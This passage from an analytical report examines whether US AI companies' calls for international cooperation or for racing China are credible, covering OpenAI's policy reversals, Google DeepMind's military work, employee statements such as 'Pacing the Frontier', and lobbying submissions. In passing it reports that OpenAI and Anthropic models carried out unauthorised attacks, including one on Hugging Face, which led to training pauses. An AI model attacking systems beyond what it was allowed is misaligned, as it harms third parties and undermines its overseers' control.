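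The newer contrast leaves more room for an agreement with China, but it also suits OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. In the October interview, Altman called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. He has not given up the older contrast either. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reported it as his preferred framing on 27 July 2026, the same week he spoke to reporters about pacing.

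### Four explanations

The Chinese model R1 cannot have prompted either the Washington Post article or the Economic Blueprint, because DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, after both were published. In the article, Altman cited China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Both date from 2017, long before OpenAI proposed its inspectorate.

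Chinese progress may later have strengthened OpenAI's race message. Altman told senators in May 2025 that America led by "not a huge amount of time". He has also said that DeepSeek's models influenced OpenAI's decisions (Malik, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*). By February 2026, he thought some Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas (eWeek, *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*, 2026).

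In the summer of 2026, just as OpenAI was moving towards pacing, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A close rival makes an agreement more valuable because slowing down alone becomes riskier. But if Chinese progress can justify both racing and cooperating, it does not explain why OpenAI chose one over the other. Altman said in October that OpenAI's best unreleased models were far stronger than anything a Chinese company had. If so, OpenAI could slow down at less risk than a comparison of released models suggests.

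Altman first set out the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI while Biden was president, and he told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won the election. Trump's arrival therefore did not start the change in OpenAI's position. It is a more plausible explanation for the next stage, when OpenAI described regulation as an obstacle and Altman stopped asking for licences.

In 2026, OpenAI was not simply repeating the administration's message. On 8 September, Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The next day, Lehane published his call for standards on slowing or stopping AI development. But OpenAI was not defying a united government, since Bessent himself was soon arranging talks with China.

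Growing capital needs may help explain the change. The race texts of 2024 and 2025 all ask for infrastructure or the money to build it. Altman's article called for data centres and power plants, the Blueprint for investment, and the September 2025 paper for loan guarantees. OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan also combined the race argument with such a request. Altman testified to the Senate the day after OpenAI announced a global expansion of Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project. The requests made alongside the race argument are better evidence for this explanation than the dates alone.

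OpenAI needed even more money in 2026. Investors had put in about $70 billion by February, and the company was trying to raise another $100 billion. Talking about slowing down would not usually help a company raise money. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 13% on the first trading day after Altman's September post, although other AI shares fell too. Altman had by then ruled out a share sale in 2026, so OpenAI had one less reason to reassure investors, but it still needed capital. That need can explain why OpenAI stressed the race, but not why it then called for pacing.

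Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* noted, two months before the Washington Post article. By that summer, half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Goldman. The timing of these departures fits the first change well. But Altman co-wrote the 2023 proposal and wrote the 2024 article, so new colleagues can at most have influenced which of his views he stressed.

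Staff turnover is a poor explanation for the second change. Lehane signed both the Economic Blueprint and the September 2026 call for global standards. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, became one of the company's strongest advocates of slowing down.

The dates cannot separate the effects of staff departures and capital needs in 2024, or of capital needs and the new administration in January 2025, when OpenAI was asking that administration to help it build. Of the four explanations, capital needs best explain the race message, mainly because of what OpenAI was requesting. None of the four explains the return to cooperation well. The behaviour of OpenAI's own models is a better explanation for the firm steps of July to September 2026. Lehane gave a similar explanation for OpenAI's position on four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse, writing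 that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. But in November 2025, eight months before the break-in, OpenAI had already raised the possibility of a slowdown.

### Whether the second reversal makes the first more believable

OpenAI's calls for speed in 2025 and for pacing in 2026 can be read as one policy, applied first to weaker models and then to stronger ones. On this view, a company that judges danger by the evidence should change what it calls for when the evidence changes. OpenAI opposed heavy rules for models well below the frontier in 2023, and did so again in November 2025 and October 2026.

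Altman's testimony is the main difficulty. In 2023 he asked Congress to require licences, but in 2025, when the models were stronger, he asked it not to slow companies down. A policy that responded to the growing danger would have become stricter.

On another reading, the second reversal makes the first look more like salesmanship. In June 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in an international organisation that could slow AI down. If so, he presumably believed it in May 2025, when he told senators that America had to keep winning and hardly mentioned safety. If he did not believe it then, the June statement is misleading about OpenAI's past position.

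Altman probably still believed in the 2023 proposal when he left it out of his 2025 testimony. OpenAI returned to the idea in November 2025, under the same president and before any of its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI aimed its strongest calls for speed at American officials who could grant permits or lend money, while Altman made his warmest appeals for cooperation in Beijing and New Delhi. The second reversal therefore makes the 2023 proposal look more sincere and the 2025 testimony less so.

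OpenAI wants both an American lead in AI and international limits on the most powerful AI, and it has never withdrawn either aim. The Chinese government can reasonably believe that Altman is sincere about slowing down and still doubt that he will keep calling for it, because he kept quiet about it the last time OpenAI was asking the US government for help.

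## Google DeepMind's proposals and Google's national-security work

At OpenAI, Altman called for both cooperation and speed. Google appears to divide the two messages between different people. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, calls for international bodies to keep AI safe. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, supplies DeepMind's Gemini models to the US military.

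Hassabis has called for cooperation, but he has also written that democracies should lead in AI. He did so in a February 2025 post he co-signed, in which Google revised its AI principles and dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### What Hassabis has proposed

In 2025, Hassabis described his most ambitious plan, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The plan has three parts, each modeled on an existing institution.

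| Model | What the body would do | What this implies for China |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Bring leading researchers together for the last steps towards AGI | Chinese scientists could take part |
| IAEA | Watch for dangerous AI projects and deal with them | Inspectors would need access to Chinese projects |
| United Nations | Let many countries decide how to use the resulting systems | China would have a say, along with many others |

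At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company in the world agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and spoke of his old dream of an "international CERN equivalent for AI", as quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026). Under that condition, Google would not have to do anything until its American and Chinese rivals had all agreed.

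A joint laboratory would also do nothing about projects outside it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, argues for a body like the IAEA instead. It says political agreement often comes before the technical details, as it did with the ozone treaties. Hassabis's full plan includes a monitor, so the objection applies mainly when he mentions only CERN.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has doubted that governments will agree on international rules for AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules work only when most nations accept them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He thought such agreement was "very difficult for the world to do". That June, he said at a London festival that cooperation was essential but that geopolitical tensions were making it harder, according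 to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published in July 2026, proposes that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the federal government oversees. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

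The essay never names China. The rules could cover frontier models from any country, so a Chinese developer might have to pass American tests to sell in the United States. China would have no guaranteed part in writing the rules, however, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why it would heed an American body. Hassabis hoped the body would be a starting point for international cooperation on shared standards, but the proposal itself is for domestic regulation.

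Speaking privately to other AI leaders, Hassabis instead compared the new organisation to the IAEA, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026). He had also discussed the plan with Bessent and with Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser to Trump. The comparisons to FINRA and the IAEA have very different implications for Beijing, because China belongs to the IAEA and could never belong to FINRA. He may have meant only that both organisations check dangerous activities, but a Chinese official who read both reports would still want to know which organisation he had in mind as a model.

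Hassabis has continued to support restraint. In September he and other AI leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's call for pacing (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). On 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the importance of AI regulation, according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

### From Project Maven to classified networks

According to the software company MindStudio, DeepMind's founders agreed to sell to Google in 2014 only after Google promised never to use their AI for military purposes or surveillance. Four years later, Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It then published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally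 accepted norms (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

Google removed that pledge on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Hassabis explained the new principles in *Responsible AI* (2025), a post on Google's blog. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They added that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

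Google replaced the ban with a promise to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It would also consider whether a customer needed specially developed AI or only general-purpose technology that was already widely available. Because the company weighs benefits and risks internally, outsiders cannot see when it has broken its word, as they could with a ban.

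Hassabis defended the change within days. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but that "some countries are building them", as quoted in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He was comfortable that Google had the right committees and senior people to handle such questions.

Google was one of four AI companies to receive Pentagon awards in July 2025, and the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform with Gemini that December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. Hassabis said at a staff meeting in January 2026 that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times.

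On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military AI work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a deal for such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

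Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows Gemini to be used for "any lawful governmental purpose". It states that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but it does not let Google veto lawful government decisions, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

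Google responded briefly to its staff. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in an internal newsletter that Google supported the emerging consensus on lawful use of AI, but he did not mention a deal. Google later told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so. A spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

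The objections have continued. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the military contracts. On 12 November, two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot on recognising them at DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith. Organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

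### Who has the authority to speak

If formal authority determines who speaks for a company, Pichai speaks for Google. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis still works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" (9to5Google, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, 2026). He can therefore advise on a slowdown but lacks the authority to order one.

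A statement's place of publication is also a clue to its authority. The 2025 post appeared on Google's blog and announced a change in company policy. Hassabis published his 2026 framework on his own Substack page, and Axios called it a personal manifesto. When reporters asked about the plan in August, Google's spokesperson said that safe AI was crucial to society and that Hassabis was uniquely placed to advance it. The spokesperson praised Hassabis and supported the goal, but did not commit Google to submit its models to anyone.

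A foreign official can check titles and bylines more easily than almost anything else about a company, but even these can lead to mistakes. The 新浪网 report of 1 December still called Hassabis DeepMind's chief executive nearly four months after he gave up the post, so a reader in Beijing could have taken his remarks for a statement by the person in charge of building Gemini.

### Who controls the computers and the people

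Google's formal authority matters more because DeepMind cannot act without Google's resources. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* quotes Pichai describing the team formed when Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis in 2023 as "backed by the computational resources of Google". Whoever allocates those computers decides how large the next training run will be. Google can also sell access to a finished model without asking the researchers who built it.

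Researchers control their own labour, and Google has been losing people it wanted to keep. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. But employees' bargaining power has fallen since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed internal mailing lists they had used for organising.

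This test also favours Pichai, and it is better for judging who could keep a promise than who makes one sincerely. Outsiders can apply it only roughly. Alphabet's total spending is public, but Beijing could judge much better whether Google was slowing down if it knew what share goes to training rather than to serving customers.

### Who has won past disputes

Past disputes within Google are better evidence than an organisation chart because they show what happened when people there disagreed. Employees won the dispute over Project Maven in 2018. In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. In April 2026, it signed the Pentagon deal despite the letter.

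Google held back at least once more in February 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Both the withdrawal and Google's classified deal fit the 2025 principles, which distinguish specially developed AI from general-purpose technology. The Next Web observed that this distinction may not mean much on a classified network, because the Pentagon can put a general-purpose model to military use. The public learned of the withdrawal only on the day Google confirmed the classified deal, so a foreign official who relies on public disputes will miss some of the times Google held back.

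None of these disputes shows Google overruling Hassabis. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, writes that he drafted contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and sent them to Hassabis. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who had not acted on them when Google signed the contract. Turner says Hassabis later insisted that Google's principles "haven't changed". Turner responded to the race argument by saying that Google could work with democracies and compete with China without accepting every demand from Trump.

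Hassabis may have objected to the deal privately, but the public evidence indicates that he sided with Google's management against the protesting researchers. According to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he sold DeepMind on the condition that Google would not make this kind of deal. If so, he no longer insists on that condition, at least in public.

Google and Hassabis hold the same position on military work. The fairest reading of Hassabis's statements since 2025 is probably that he wants democracies to win the AI race but would prefer that there were no race. No public dispute has tested whether Google would give up part of its lead for an international agreement to limit AI, so its record on military contracts is only indirect evidence of how it would respond.

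### What this means for an official in Beijing

Suppose a Chinese official is 80% sure that Hassabis would accept verified limits on Google's AI. He thinks there is a 25% chance that Hassabis's view would decide the matter. If it did not, he would put the chance that Google accepted at 30%. His overall estimate is then:

(0.25 × 80%) + (0.75 × 30%) = 42.5%

The figures are invented, but they show where more evidence would help. If the official became completely certain that Hassabis was sincere, the official's estimate would rise only to 47.5%. If the official instead came to think that Hassabis had a 50% chance of deciding the matter, it would rise to 55%. Another speech by Hassabis can do little more than confirm his sincerity. Beijing would learn more from a statement by Pichai that Google would accept inspections alongside Chinese developers, because Pichai controls the computers.

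## Employees who sign risk statements and the companies that employ them

On 28 July 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, signed a public statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within a day. Google's corporate account had posted nothing about it by the next morning, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). A foreign official who saw Sekhon's name on the list of signatories would want to know to what extent he was speaking for Google.

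An employee's personal view commits nobody else. The website of the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), carries a notice that the comments there are personal and do not necessarily represent any company. A signature means more when it comes from a leader who could act on it. Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, and he could delay a training run. A corporate endorsement remains in place after that leader leaves, and employees and journalists can quote it back to the company. But it does not commit the company to act unless it names a date or a danger level at which the company would do so.

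### Four statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it, as did several Chinese academics. Fortune (2023) noted that nobody from Meta signed. The statement requests no specific action, which made it easy for competitors to sign together. James Manyika of Google also signed, and less than two years later he and Hassabis explained why Google was dropping its pledge on AI weapons, a change the statement did not rule out.

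The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI or let AI do, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers give examples, such as AI that copies itself without permission, but endorse no particular list. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba signed, as did Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also mentions scientists at Microsoft. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but the leading American developers did not.

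A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, pointed out that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all pursuing superintelligence. The signatories at launch included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). More than 71,000 people eventually signed.

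Pacing the Frontier, the statement that Sekhon signed, was open only to employees of AI companies.

| Statement | Request | Signatories from AI companies | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None beyond treating the risk as a priority | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; senior Microsoft staff | Meta |
| Red Lines, September 2025 | A binding international agreement by the end of 2026 | Senior individuals at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Z.ai as a company | Leading American developers as companies |
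| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions are met | Two current OpenAI and Anthropic employees at launch | Nearly all staff of the leading developers |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for developing tools to slow AI | More than 1,000 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive | xAI |

Very few employees signed the 2025 call for a ban, which would have stopped their employers' most ambitious work, while more than a thousand signed the 2026 statement, which asks nothing of their employers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the organisers of the 2025 call were recruiting the general public and because OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week before the 2026 statement appeared.

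Wording mattered to Dean Ball. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball called the 2025 superintelligence statement counterproductive. He doubted that research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe, and he feared the global authority needed to enforce it. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed Pacing the Frontier. He said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

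### The request and the count

Pacing the Frontier is a few sentences long. Its signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development at the frontier.

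The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their own comments vary much more than that suggests. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, fears every future he can foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a prepared plan than an improvised one. A signature alone therefore does not show whether the person wants AI to slow down.

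Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, found the text too soft. He thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control, rather than an option to buy time. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, but judged that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. He is probably right, given how few employees signed the proposed ban in 2025.

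On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, listed OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

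The senior signatories include Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, several of Anthropic's co-founders, and Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided each company's signatures from the first evening by its staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

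The two companies' endorsements differ in a way that would matter to the Chinese government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and linked it to its own research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI, which helped word the petition, said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". The employees had asked the U.S. government to support an international effort, which the United States could lead but would not have to.

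### What signatories wrote about China

The statement does not name China, so the "international effort" it requests could include China or only American allies. If it included only allies, the request would not be a cooperation message. The 70 public comments give some idea of what signatories meant.

Only three of the employees name China. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at the various companies know that the others also want to slow down. His colleague Michael Thiessen wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that "we" should work with it. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily, but he feared that an arms race with China would lead developers to take terrible risks.

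Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, came closest to urging the United States to win the race. He wanted the country to "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow down while its competitors advanced. He thought any international arrangement had to be enforceable and keep countries outside it from gaining an advantage. Ball, writing elsewhere, thought the United States and China would be enough to start such an arrangement.

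None of the comments from Anthropic's employees mentions China. But the day before, in a post on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, Amodei had warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States and asked for a crackdown on distillation, according to Willison. His employees may have been thinking about other dangers. Seventy volunteers are a poor sample of the signatories, but their comments show that the request was broad enough for both Thiessen and Moore to sign.

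### When employers disagree with their staff

Critics sometimes say that AI companies let their staff sign warnings and then lobby against what the warnings call for. The clearest public conflict over Pacing the Frontier was at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg said on the day his chief scientist signed it that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

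Zuckerberg openly disagreed with his staff, but no known lobbying record shows Meta or another employer working against the statement. American disclosure forms would not settle the matter, because companies must list the issues they lobby on but need not say which side they took. Their political spending is a separate way to test whether they worked against it.

The Next Web also saw a contradiction in an open letter of 24 July, in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies defended open-weight models. OpenAI signed that letter and endorsed the employees' statement. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the release of models and the other the speed of automated research, but they are in tension in practice. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, and inspectors would struggle to find everyone who was building on them.

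At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive signed with his employees, and the company endorsed the text. Anthropic's 533 signatures are therefore good evidence of the company's position, but less evidence of each signer's courage. Zhao and his 61 colleagues at Meta took a position that their chief executive, Zuckerberg, was attacking, so their signatures are better evidence that they meant it. They are poor evidence of Meta's position, because Zuckerberg runs the company. An official in Beijing who counted only signatures would miss this difference.

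Petitions to an employer are a harder test than petitions to a government. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies early in 2026 to keep the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to give up. Google could have done what they asked without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but it signed its classified Pentagon deal that April.

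### What signing costs, and what resigning costs

Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names. Huxiu reports that organisers verified their identities, so the anonymous signatures are evidence of opinion inside the companies, although the signatories risked very little. Some may have feared for their jobs, while others may only have wanted to avoid attention online.

Many employees of AI companies also own shares or expect to receive them. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A slowdown could make those shares worth much less. But signing a request for tools does not cause a slowdown, so the signatories faced only a small risk of a large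 loss.

Resigning costs an employee more than signing a statement, because he immediately loses his salary and usually any unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, who had signed Pacing the Frontier, resigned from Anthropic in September. He had worked on training research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

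Two colleagues who stayed backed up part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building. These statements were awkward for employees to publish before a share sale, which makes them more believable than signatures on a statement the chief executive had also signed. They are strong evidence that people at Anthropic sincerely fear AI, but much weaker evidence that the company would accept limits, since the people Coxon describes are racing because they are afraid.

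A resignation over safety can also mislead, because the person may go on to work at another frontier developer. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Fortune (2025), and he signed the 2026 statement as an employee of Anthropic. If worried researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the share of staff who sign later petitions will fall at OpenAI and rise at Anthropic, even if nobody changes their mind. This could explain part of the gap between 3.3% and 9.8%.

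Sofia Liguori also signed in July. She resigned from Google in October over its military contracts, so her resignation does not show that she had lost faith in Google's willingness to slow down.

### Why the signatories do not stop on their own

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, wrote of the signatories, "They could just stop." The complaint is reasonable, since the signatories include a chief executive and the heads of research at OpenAI and Meta. The usual reply is that if one company slows down, another will just take the lead.

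Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, both improve at the same speed, and no third company is close. If A stops for six months, B catches up after three and is three months ahead when A resumes. The world's most advanced AI arrives three months later than it would have. If B also stops for those six months, the delay is six months and A keeps its lead. The reply is right that A loses by stopping alone, but it is wrong if it means that A's pause has no effect.

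The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories answer that the effort should be international, but this meets his objection only if China joins. Other critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The chief scientists of two smaller developers, Thinking Machines and Inherent, also signed, which is slight evidence against that suspicion. But all except 18 of the first 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

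Later events are consistent with either view of the signatories. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised attacks. On 28 August, a month after Pachocki and Chen signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. This did not break any promise by Pachocki and Chen, who had asked only for tools to use later.

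John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing those tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. The companies could also have promised to slow down for a stated period if named rivals, including Chinese ones, did the same under inspection. A company that made this promise would have to slow down only if its rivals accepted, so it would not lose its lead by waiting alone. The July statement contains no such promise.

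## What companies lobby for and which message has moved US policy

Pacing the Frontier, signed by employees of AI developers, made a single request to Washington, while their employers make many requests throughout the year through lobbyists, trade associations, written submissions and campaign donations.

A company's lobbying requests are usually better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. It can get only so many meetings with a senator, so whatever it raises there takes the place of something else. A chief executive can call for countries to cooperate without requesting anything specific, but lobbyists have to ask for a particular decision, such as stopping sales of one Nvidia chip, and anyone can check whether they got it.

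Lobbying is still an imperfect guide to what companies want, because they ask for what they think they can win. A company that badly wanted a treaty might not raise it with officials who were sure to refuse. Trade associations also make requests on their members' behalf. TechNet, a technology trade group, asked in March 2025 for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed, according to Axios (2025). Written requests may also be only a small part of the lobbying effort. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments, treats the comments as what the industry is "willing to put down on paper", and finds that companies have a far bigger advantage over other groups in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony than in these comments.

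### Four submissions to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public to suggest policies for its AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to the request on the website of NITRD, a federal research office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft replied in March.

All four wanted faster permits for power or data-centre projects. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies disagreed about much of the rest. Microsoft's entries in the table come from Axios' summary of its submission and, for chips, from a blog post by Brad Smith that Meyer used.

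| Company | State AI laws | Testing of frontier models | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override them | Voluntary, with liability protection in return | No caps for more countries; strict limits for China |
| Anthropic | No request | Build government capacity now; compel tests if evidence shows critical risks | Tighter, including new controls on Nvidia's H20 |
| Google | Override those on frontier models | Voluntary, by the developer's own government | "Balanced" controls, with less burden on US cloud companies |
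| Microsoft | None in the summary | Support for the federal standards agency, NIST | No caps for more countries; better enforcement |

OpenAI linked its policy requests to competition with China more closely than other companies did. In the submission he signed for OpenAI, Lehane (2025) wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also proposed a "Compact for AI" among American allies and partners to compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

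In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the United States to promote an international norm of "home government" testing. Each developer would work with its own government on narrow national-security tests, and other countries would accept the results. American companies would then face no foreign inspectors. The same year, Demis Hassabis was proposing nearly the opposite, an IAEA-like monitor that would have to inspect projects in several countries, including Google's.

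OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not request talks with China in their submissions, and Axios' summary of Microsoft's submission mentions no such request. The wording of the question explains part of this, since a company that sincerely wanted an agreement with Beijing might well leave it out of a reply about American dominance. But Anthropic did ask the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which mass firings had already hit hard. If it was willing to defend an agency the administration was cutting, it could also have included a paragraph on safety talks.

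### Sorting Anthropic's requests

Anthropic's (2025) submission is the easiest to sort because it lists nearly all its requests in 30 bullet points, divided into six groups.

| Group | Requests | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 4 | National-security tests designed by NIST | Neither |
| Export controls | 4 | Controls on the H20 chip | Race |
| Security of AI companies | 8 | Sharing threat intelligence with spy agencies | Race |
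| Energy | 5 | Faster approval of transmission lines | Race |
| Government use of AI | 4 | Removing barriers to buying AI | Neither |
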